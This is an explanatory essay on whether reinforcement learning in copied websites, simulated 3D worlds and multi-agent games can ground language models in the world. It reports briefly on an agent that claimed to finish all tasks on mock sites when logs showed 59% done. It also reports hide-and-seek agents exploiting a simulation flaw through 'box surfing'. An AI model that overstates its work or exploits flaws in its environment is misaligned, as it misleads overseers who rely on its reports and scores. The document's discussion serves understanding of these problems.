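# Can reinforcement learning in interactive environments ground language models in the real world?

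## Environments, pretraining and the meanings of grounding

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text that people have written. Developers now take a model trained on a large part of the internet and use reinforcement learning to train it further on tasks in an environment, which is whatever the model acts on during training, such as a website, a game or a simulated house. This practice has revived an old question in philosophy and cognitive science about how words come to be connected with things, a connection that researchers call grounding. A model that has learned about air travel only from text has encountered the word "flight" only alongside other words. Whether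 learning to book flights by trial and error would connect the word to anything outside language depends on what happens during the booking and on what kind of connection is meant.

### One booking, step by step

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) provides working copies of eleven popular websites for testing and training such models. One of them, FlyUnified, imitates the United Airlines site. A visitor can search for flights, pick seats, buy tickets and manage an itinerary, but the flights aren't real, and the prices, availability and date never change. The reasons for building a copy are mostly practical. Training means repeating the same task many times, often with thousands of agents at once. "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked," Div Garg, whose company built FlyUnified, says in The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*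 (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. Live sites also change. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a newer collection of 153 copied websites, reports results from running two standard tests on the live web. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one, and 22% of the tasks in the other were out of date.

Suppose a user asks for a one-way ticket to Chicago on a certain day, with a window seat. The language model is the agent. At each turn it receives an observation, the current page as a screenshot or text, and produces an action, such as clicking a date or typing in a field. The site's code then updates the site's state and the page, and the next turn begins. An observation shows only part of the situation, so a good agent has to look for missing information. For example, the seat map may be on a page the agent has not opened yet.

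An episode is one attempt, from the opening page until the model signals that it has finished. A program then compares the site's data before and after the episode, looking for the changes that a correct booking would have made. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a correct booking and 0 for anything else. If the task is only to find information, the site's data don't change, so Garg and colleagues have a language model judge the answer against a list of criteria. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, whether a program, a model or a person.

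It matters that the grader checks the site's records instead of relying on the agent's report. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on mock rail, hotel and shopping sites that log every relevant event. One combination of model and software reported finishing all 152 tasks, but only 59% were complete according to the log. The check is strict. In one rail task with seven conditions, an agent that picks the wrong fare but meets the other six scores zero. If the reward had depended on the agent's own report, training would have reinforced claiming success, whether or not the task was done.

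Agents have become much better at such work. The best model Garg and colleagues tested in spring 2025 completed 41% of their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes 87% of the tasks on the different test in *WebHarbor*, according to the program checks.

### How reward changes the policy

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. When the agent is a language model, the model itself is the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an action is a short sequence of tokens. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023), the score of an action such as "turn left" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The agent then chooses among the possible actions according to these scores.

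Policy-gradient methods, the usual way of training language models on rewards, adjust these probabilities directly. The agent makes *N* attempts at the same booking from the same opening page. Since the model picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. The trainer then moves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

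Here θ stands for the weights, τᵢ for the actions in attempt *i*, π(τᵢ) for the probability that the policy gave to those actions, Rᵢ for the reward of the attempt and R̄ for the average reward of all *N* attempts. The last factor is the direction in which moving the weights makes the actions of attempt *i* more likely. The bracket determines how far the weights move, and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. If two of eight attempts end in a correct booking, the average is 0.25, so the last factor is multiplied by +0.75 for each success and by −0.25 for each failure. The formula reinforces every action in a successful attempt equally, whether or not it contributed to the success, and it takes many attempts for the effect on pointless actions to average out.

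*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, in which another baseline can replace the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, uses the group's average reward as the baseline and also divides by the spread of the rewards.

Now let all eight attempts fail. The average is 0, every bracket is 0, and the weights stay where they are. Eight successes have the same effect, since each reward of 1 then equals the average. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, deals with this by sampling extra tasks and throwing out those on which every attempt got the same result. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same dead spot for agents that use tools. How often it occurs is simple to work out. If the policy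 succeeds with probability *p*, then, as *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) notes, the chance that all *N* attempts get the same reward is

$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

With eight attempts this comes to less than 1% when *p* is one half, and to 92% when *p* is one in a hundred.

A group of failures gives no learning signal because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes a fixed score instead, +1 for success and −1 for failure, so that a group of failures still pushes the policy away from what it did. This helps when success is uncommon but does little when success is almost absent, because there are far more ways to fail than the agent has tried, and the pushes away from failures nearly cancel out on average.

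In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a copy of the flight search form from Alaska Airlines' mobile site. The page had more than 200 elements, and a typical episode needed at least 11 actions. Even with partial credit for each correct field, an agent acting at random had a chance of less than 10⁻²⁰ of getting any positive reward. A reward this rare under the starting policy is called a sparse reward, and an agent will not find it by trial and error alone. Liu and colleagues therefore derived rough outlines of the steps (click on a text box, then type something) from each of a set of human demonstrations, and had the agent explore only within those outlines. On the simpler version of the form, a single demonstration was enough for an average reward of 0.97 out of 1.

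### What pretraining changes

Agents built on language models start instead with pretraining on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training then compares this estimate with the actual next token and shifts the weights to make that token more probable in that context and the others less so. Zhang and colleagues class this as behaviour cloning, the imitation of a fixed record of what people did.

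An agent's prior is what it brings to an environment before learning anything there. The network that Liu and colleagues trained had to learn from demonstrations and rewards that a city goes in a box marked "From". A pretrained model has already seen that convention many times. *WebHarbor*'s comparison includes Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open model pretrained on images as well as text. As released, it completes 53% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites. These tasks differ from the 2018 ones, so the comparison is loose, but the difference between about one half and 10⁻²⁰ is too large for that to matter much. At one half, nearly every group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which provides the differences in outcome that the formula needs.

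An agent trained by reinforcement learning from random weights must learn everything from reward, including how to read the page. If the model is pretrained, reinforcement learning at first shifts probability among things the model can already do. Researchers disagree about how far it can extend the model's abilities.

Reinforcement learning in an interactive environment also differs from more pretraining. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token and stays the same whatever the model predicts. In a web-browsing episode, the model is given no correct token, and its clicks determine which pages it sees next and therefore what it learns from.

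In an interactive environment, something other than the model determines what comes next. If an agent types a date in the wrong format, the form rejects it, however plausible the date looked. The hope that environments might ground language models rests largely on this kind of feedback. In training on human preferences, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the model gets no outside feedback until the response is scored. Carta and colleagues point out that each next state is simply the text so far plus the token the model has just added.

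### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of what is missing without grounding. It asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each unknown word leads only to more unknown words, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. The task is difficult but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn a *first* language from the dictionary alone, and that any system that handles nothing but symbols is in this position. Its output may mean a great deal to us, but we supply the meaning, as readers do when they read a book.

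A word can get its meaning from other words that are already connected to the world. If "horse" and "stripes" already have a meaning, a definition can build "zebra" from them. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how few words could be grounded by other means if definitions are to supply the rest. Harnad proposed that the basic words are connected to the world through the senses. A person can tell horses from donkeys by features of what they see, and "horse" is the name of the category they learn to pick out.

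Harnad had rule-based programs in mind, and thought neural networks were likely to be part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, and they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of the symbols that older programs used. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this alone doesn't solve the problem, because the vectors of a model trained only on text represent how tokens occur with other tokens. They call this a "carousel of numbers", after Harnad's merry-go-round, though they believe that some models do escape it.

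### Six meanings of one word

Much of the disagreement over whether a model can be grounded arises because people use the word for different kinds of connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds, and Carta and colleagues add functional grounding, the kind that reinforcement learning most obviously targets.

| Sense | What it connects | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the particular thing in the world that it is about | "O'Hare" with the airport in Chicago |
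| Sensorimotor | A word with perception and movement within the same system | "Window seat" with the look of the seat map and the click that selects a place on it |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Layover" with "connection" and "gate" |
| Communicative | What one speaker means with what the other takes it to mean | User and agent settling which Friday "next Friday" is |
| Epistemic | A phrase with an entry in a store of information | A flight number with its row in the timetable |
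| Functional | A model's knowledge with how a given environment works, so that acting on it succeeds there | Knowing that this site wants the travel date before it will show fares |

Functional grounding is always relative to an environment, which Carta and colleagues say can be the physical world or a simulation with its own physics. An agent can therefore be functionally grounded in FlyUnified, where prices never change, but not in United's real site, where a fare may change between the search and the payment.

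### The question in testable form

Asking whether reinforcement learning grounds language models therefore means asking which kind of grounding it could supply, through which environment, and how we could tell. Some kinds need little reinforcement learning, since pretraining on text already supplies abundant relational grounding and a link to a database supplies epistemic grounding. Communicative grounding requires an environment with someone else in it, and sensorimotor grounding requires one with something to perceive and move. Screenshots and mouse clicks offer a rather limited form of sensorimotor interaction.

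Referential grounding is the hardest kind to test. A perfect score on FlyUnified would not settle whether a model has it, because a sceptic could accept that every booking was correct and still hold that the words mean something only to the user. FlyUnified is also a copy, and its flights do not exist. If words come to be about things through contact with those things, training there could connect a flight number with a record on the site, but not with an aircraft.

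Functional grounding predicts that, after training, the agent will succeed more often on bookings it has not practised and will cope when the same task comes with different controls. Emelyanov and colleagues built their mock sites to test this. One setting replaces a pop-up calendar with a plain date field while the request and the check stay the same. However, their published scores do not yet separate the altered tasks from the originals. If the claim is about the real web, success on the mock sites must also carry over to live ones.

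*WebHarbor* tests that last prediction. Its team took a four-billion-weight model already trained on examples of web use and trained it further by reinforcement learning, only on copied sites. Its average score on two live-web tests rose from 54% to 76%, while a model with the same starting point that trained on live sites scored 71%. The training set contained no copies of the 15 websites in one of those tests, so the model cannot have memorised their layouts during this training. This is good evidence that functional grounding extends beyond the copies, but mostly for finding information. In the other live test, 128 of the 139 tasks that were valid for all three agents in the team's analysis were requests for information. The gains on transactions were measured on other self-hosted sites, so we don't yet know whether an agent that has learned to book on a copy can buy a ticket on an airline's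 live site.

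## The view that agents should learn in rich simulated worlds

A copy of an airline's website is a narrow environment to learn in. It has no objects to pick up or rooms to explore, and almost everything an agent can do there is a variation on one task. Before language models became dominant, many researchers in reinforcement learning wanted to train agents in a much larger simulated world with space, objects and physics. An agent would start out knowing almost nothing, and would learn to see, move, plan and follow instructions because it needed those skills to earn rewards.

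On this view, an agent acquires intelligence by coping with a sufficiently rich world, and the engineer's main job is to supply that world. To fetch a striped ladder from somewhere in a building, for example, an agent has to tell objects from walls, turn towards what it needs to look at, remember which rooms it has searched and connect the word "ladder" with something it can see. Nobody has to program these abilities one by one, because each of them raises the chance of reward. If the rooms, objects and instructions change between attempts, the agent can't rely on a memorised route and has to learn skills that work in many situations. It can also check a guess by walking over and looking, which a system that only reads cannot do.

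### Blocks and toy cars

Terry Winograd built SHRDLU at MIT and described it in 1971. This pioneering program connected English to a simulated world, but it did not learn its words. *SHRDLU the Robot* explains that the program controlled a simulated robot arm above a simulated table of coloured blocks, while the user typed instructions and read the replies as subtitles on a screen. SHRDLU answered questions, carried out commands and accepted new information in ordinary English. According to Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, it combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the rest of the conversation and about the world.

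SHRDLU had a good deal of functional grounding within the limits of its table, because acting on its knowledge of the blocks moved the right blocks. But *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) points out that Winograd had to write in the grammar and the physical meaning of every word beforehand, so the program could not learn a new concept or action.

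In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this whole tradition's starting assumption that perception can give a reasoning program a ready-made list of named things. In a classic puzzle of the time, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description doesn't help the program decide whether the bananas are rotten. The right description depends on the task, so a programmer who supplies it has already solved part of the problem. Brooks also argued that the symbols make sense only to an observer who knows from experience what they stand for, which is close to the complaint Harnad published that year.

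Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. It must therefore get all its knowledge through sensors and express all its goals as physical action, without relying on typed input and output. He argued that such a robot has little need for a detailed internal description of its surroundings if it senses them in the right way and often enough, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete.

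His robots showed how much this approach could do with very little computation. One of them, Allen, sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away without hitting anything. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it back, and moved in the direction of the sum of these forces. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose entire control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects and stopped just short of them because one layer of the program drove them towards movement and another halted them near obstacles. No part of the program contained the goal of following at a distance.

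Brooks used evolution to explain why a field that wanted human-level intelligence should begin with toy cars. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. By his dates, humans have existed for 2.5 million years and writing for less than 5,000. He reasoned that if evolution spent nearly all its time on moving and sensing, those must be the hard parts, and language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple to add afterward. He also considered the opposite explanation, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, but answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own.

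That answer considers only the robots of the 1980s, and the time evolution took is a doubtful guide to what engineers will find hard. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, makes this objection in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so it cannot have learned to run by trial and error. Evolution built that ability in, and people who train neural networks are not repeating that process.

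Brooks's work is also an imperfect precedent for training agents in simulated worlds. He and his colleagues designed their robots' behaviour by hand, layer by layer, and the robots described above did not learn. His slogan is even an argument against simulators, since a simulated room contains only the details that somebody put into it. Later researchers kept his emphasis on sensing and acting, but they added learning and replaced the physical world with simulators, where an agent can make millions of attempts without damaging a robot.

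### Scoring an agent in every possible world

If agents should learn by acting, someone has to decide in which environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave an extremely general answer to a neighbouring question, which is how to score an agent. They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

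$$\Upsilon(\pi)\;=\;\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. The best policy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but if they were biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

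The value V is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. The sum is over E, the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. This limit keeps the values finite.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its results in all environments.

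The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight. The score also depends on how wide a range of environments the agent can handle. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue fails in the rest. It scores lower than a crude program that records which action earned a reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

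However, nobody can use the formula to choose a training set. No program can compute K for every environment, so the weights are unknown, and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter call it a definition, not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the measure in the limit, which makes it hard to build a test from it.

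Even exact weights would be unsuitable for choosing training environments. Suppose that a simulated house takes at least a million bits to specify. Its weight is then at most 2 to the power of −1,000,000, and a developer who drew environments in proportion to their weights would in practice never draw it or anything like it. Giving houses more weight requires a judgement that houses matter, and the formula is designed to exclude such judgements. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but objects to the weights on other grounds, rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for them. This leaves designers with advice to use a wide range of environments but no guidance on which to include.

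### Atari games, web pages and mazes

In practice, researchers mostly used games because they were already available. The Arcade Learning Environment (2013) gave them a common interface to a large collection of old Atari games. OpenAI's Gym (2016) did the same for many other kinds of environment, so that one learning program could run on all of them. Agents became very good at individual games, but their skill at one did not carry over to others. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges this limit in the company's own AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each.

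OpenAI's Universe, also from 2016, tried to escape this by letting an agent operate ordinary software as a person does, with a screen, keyboard and mouse, so that every game and website could become a training environment. World of Bits (2017) applied the idea to tasks on web pages. Karpathy, who worked on such an agent within Universe, told Patel that the work came far too early. Random clicking rarely earned a reward, a problem that Liu and colleagues later measured on their flight form. OpenAI has since abandoned Universe, and Karpathy now believes that such agents needed a language model first. He also calls the years spent on games "a bit of a misstep". He wanted an agent that could do an accountant's job, and never saw how winning games would lead to one.

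DeepMind Lab (2016) gives an agent a simulated body in a three-dimensional world, which it sees from its own point of view and explores by moving and looking around. Researchers can configure the world's layouts and objects for each experiment. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-wrote the paper that introduced it.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind in the years before 2020, has described the thinking behind this choice on the podcast *Manifold*. He told the host, Hsu, that the most notable thing to him was how little work the company did on language. Most of that work used language to steer agents inside simulators. Ngo attributes this to the leadership's belief that "you needed grounded, embodied data in order to be intelligent". He says Hassabis and Legg, who had both come from neuroscience, bet very heavily on embodiment. He recalls that the people who held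 the view most strongly worked on multi-agent worlds, where the other agents supply much of the richness.

This is one former employee's memory, and Ngo says he worked more with Legg than with Hassabis. But Hassabis co-wrote the 2017 paper by Hermann and colleagues, which made a similar claim at the time. Its opening paragraph states that agents' "understanding of language must be grounded and embodied". That claim is narrower than the one Ngo reports, since it concerns language and not intelligence in general, and the paper presents an experiment alongside it.

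### Learning words by fetching things

Hermann and colleagues extended DeepMind Lab to include written instructions. Their agent received a small colour image of what was in front of it and an instruction such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The room might contain that ladder, a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, and the agent lost points for picking any of the other three. The objects came in 40 shapes, 13 colours and 9 surface patterns, and their positions changed every time. The agent was a single neural network that began with no knowledge of English or of what objects look like.

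In the first, much simpler test, the agent stood in a room equally far from two objects and read a single word that described only one of them. It received +1 for picking the right object and −1 for the wrong one, and the episode ended after 300 steps if it had picked neither. The test used 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades.

The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It received a reward only when it happened to pick something up, and it made no use of what it saw on the way. Hermann and colleagues therefore trained the network on four more tasks at the same time: to predict the next image from the current image and its own action, to predict the words of the instruction from what was in view, to predict rewards, and to practise estimating how much reward was still to come. The agent that did all four learned fastest.

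This result fits poorly with the view that acting and reward are central. The agent learned what a "ladder" looks like only once it was also predicting images and words, and predicting a word from an image requires no reward. Hermann and colleagues did not train a passive observer on the same images for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the agent's own movement contributed.

The paper shows more clearly that the agent could use words outside the scenes in which it had learned them. In one test, the agent trained on about 90% of the possible pairs of colour and shape and then had to handle the rest. It could follow an unfamiliar combination if it knew both words, even when it had only ever met the words in pairs and had to work out for itself which part of "blue ladder" meant the colour. The agent also applied "larger" and "smaller" almost perfectly to shapes that had not appeared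 with those words in training. It was less accurate when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, though still clearly better than chance.

Words also became easier to learn as the agent learned more of them. The team measured how quickly it learned the names of 20 new shapes. An agent that already knew two other shape words was notably faster than a beginner, because a beginner spends much of its time learning to see and steer. An agent that knew 20 other shape words was faster still.

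Agents had more trouble learning in larger spaces. The agent needed a course of four lessons to learn to fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, and only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next. Another agent learned three kinds of instruction in a single room but could not learn them from scratch in two rooms joined by a corridor. It eventually learned to follow them in the larger layout when the team trained it in one room first.

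The result is fairly full sensorimotor grounding, much richer than screenshots and clicks provide, because the agent connects words with both what it sees and where it goes. But every test used the same simulator and the same stock of objects. The agent applies "ladder" to DeepMind Lab's ladders in many colours and patterns, and the experiment gives no reason to expect it to recognise a photograph of a ladder.

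### XLand

Four years later, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presented XLand, DeepMind's attempt to build a vast world with automatically generated tasks. Each task combines a landscape of platforms and ramps, a goal for each of up to three players, and the behaviour of the other players. The landscape contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and each player carries a gadget that either freezes objects in place or briefly removes objects and players from the world. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent earns one point for each time step when its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute episode.

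Stooke and colleagues calculate that a nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes, and that the relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. According to DeepMind, the final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps, equivalent to more than 800 years of play at human speed.

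Most tasks in so large a space are either too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. The training program therefore tested each candidate task with ten attempts by the agent and ten by a random policy. It kept the task only if the agent reliably did better than the random policy but had not yet mastered the task. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, whereas XLand selects them by what the current agent can learn from, so the selection changes as the agent improves.

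In the first two of the five generations, Stooke and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which taught it to change things in the world. In later generations, new agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous one and then trained on the ordinary reward. An agent that started from scratch without the selection of tasks or the doing and undoing of goals learned nothing meaningful, so, as in the experiment with 59 words, rewarding success in a rich world was not enough.

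The main test used 11,746 tasks that the agents had never trained on. The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of them, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible for a person too. Most of these required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor. Because one point out of 900 is a low standard, they also compared the agent's scores with those of the best mixture of agents trained so far. The median was 112% of that reference. This shows that the agent had overtaken its predecessors, but it does not measure how close the agent came to perfect play.

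DeepMind tested the agent on 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not arise in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. It also moved blocks until an arrangement satisfied its goal and then stopped, although it could not see its score. DeepMind says such behaviours often look accidental, even though they occur consistently.

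The agent failed some hand-made tasks in which it should have bridged a chasm with a ramp. No world in training had a pit without a way out, and the agent fell in and stayed there. It also failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors. In another task, the second player followed the agent everywhere, so the agent could have scored by leading that player to the right floor. The agent never discovered this because it did not experiment with what the other player would do.

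The agent's skills in searching, steering, handling objects and trying things out transferred to new games, but so did habits that only made sense in the worlds it trained in. Extra practice could correct some of these habits. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent about 30 minutes of further training on each of several hand-made tasks, including an easier version of the one with the follower. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, and it learned to lead the other player to the right floor. New agents given the same 30 minutes but no earlier training mostly scored zero. This is probably the study's best evidence that agents learn general skills in rich worlds, because it shows that the earlier training made new tasks learnable.

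All of it still happened inside XLand, where the 700,000 games share one set of controls, one physics engine and a dozen kinds of object. The games therefore differ far less from one another than chess does from driving. XLand also contains less language than the room with the ladders. The agent receives its goal as a formula built from about 200 possible relations, and never has to work out what a word refers to from a sentence it has not seen before. XLand offers a far wider range of tasks than DeepMind Lab, but very little that would connect the agent's skills with the way people talk.

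*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* continues this line of work with a DeepMind agent that adapts to new tasks within a few attempts. The agent trained in an enlarged version of XLand, again with a curriculum. DeepMind's later agent, SIMA 2, also acts in simulated worlds, but it builds on Gemini, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. It navigates and solves problems in several 3D worlds, including the commercial game Goat Simulator 3. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius calls this an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He is open-minded about its use for robots, remarking that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

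## The view that other agents make the best environment

An agent that has mastered a fixed environment has nothing more to learn from it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of the board game Go. One player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it cannot improve further. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have played for millennia. Every improvement by one player gives the other a new problem to solve.

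Leibo and colleagues worked at DeepMind, and their criticism applied to the company's own simulated worlds. They accept Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence is the ability to do well in many environments, but point out that somebody has to build those environments, which they call the "problem problem". The work is slow, much like designing video games, and an agent never becomes cleverer than its worlds require. They argue that evolution needed no designer because living things changed the conditions for one another. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the atmospheric oxygen that many later organisms came to depend on.

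Success at board games made the idea attractive. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had improved through self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of itself. Ngo told Hsu that multi-agent teams at DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to generalise self-play, and that the natural next step seemed to be having agents play together in more complex environments.

### How learners set one another tasks

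In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs an agent's learning. Hermann and colleagues wrote one by hand, with four lessons in fetching objects. In an autocurriculum, the learners produce the sequence themselves by adapting to each other.

Leibo and colleagues separate the choice of a strategy from the movements that carry it out. Suppose two agents are playing tag, and the runner starts hiding behind a wall. Running straight at the runner no longer earns the chaser any reward. The best strategy is now to go around the wall, but the chaser still has to learn the steps and turns. Once it has learned them, hiding there no longer works, and the runner has to find something else, such as blocking the way around. Neither agent needs a special incentive to explore. Each pursues reward, and because the other keeps changing which actions earn it, each ends up in unfamiliar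 situations. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

Self-play also helps with sparse rewards. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues note in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) that a beginner training against a grandmaster would never win and so would have no reward to learn from. Against a copy of itself, in a game without draws, it wins about half the time, so it has both successes and failures to learn from.

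Leibo and colleagues call a challenge exogenous when it comes from a competitor, as in tag or Go. A long series of such challenges is an arms race. They call a challenge endogenous when it comes from conflict among the members of a group who would all gain by cooperating. On a shared pasture, for instance, a herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the damage. The pasture deteriorates, and one herder who holds back cannot prevent it. The group can agree to punish overgrazing, but punishing takes effort, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Solving that problem takes a further rule, which creates a new temptation to shirk.

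The evidence for endogenous autocurricula is thinner. Leibo and colleagues cite a simulation in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a common resource. Their evidence for the longer sequence, in which each solution creates the next problem, comes from human institutions and biology.

### Why the sequence can stall

An autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies without producing better ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches the opponent to play paper, which makes scissors the best reply, which makes rock the best reply again. Leibo and colleagues explain that the same can happen in larger games if a new generation of agents forgets how to beat an old strategy, which then returns. Successful self-play programs therefore train against a large and varied set of their earlier versions as well as the latest one.

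A game with few strategies tends to settle at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play has kept producing new ones. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human experts' standard sequences of moves, then replaced some of them.

Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." Other animals have arms races too, but they don't accumulate inventions as people do. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to human culture, which preserves discoveries for an exceptionally long time, so that one generation can build on what another has found instead of cycling through the same discoveries.

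Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán, Leibo and colleagues wrote that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning innovation that builds on earlier innovation. They report that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the range of viable strategies shrinks as the players improve, until only a few remain that beat one another in a cycle. They suggest combining competition with culture, lasting relationships and learning from others.

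Researchers still make the basic argument despite these disappointments. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to agents built on language models, on the grounds that a system can learn no more complexity than its data or environment contains. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses language models that can also process images.

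### Hide-and-seek

Researchers in artificial life tried to start arms races inside computers in the early 1990s. In Tierra (1992), programs competed for computing resources. In Polyworld (1994), agents competed and mated in a flat world. Karl Sims (1994) evolved both the bodies and the behaviour of creatures in a three-dimensional world. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that competition in such systems has often surprised the designers by producing creatures that exploit errors in the simulation.

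At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) continued this tradition with reinforcement learning in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects, and lock them so that only their own team can unlock them. They receive the position, speed and size of whatever is in view, along with readings from 30 distance sensors, but no images.

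A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward. From then on, the hiders get +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. Agents get no direct reward for moving boxes or ramps.

The agents nevertheless went through six strategies. Baker and colleagues give approximate figures for when the first five appeared, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) gives the figure for the sixth.

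| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | From early on |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking it | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the fort | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding a box to the fort ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | 458 million |

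Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the simulation lets an agent move itself whether or not it is touching the floor, so an agent that grips the box it is standing on moves the box too.

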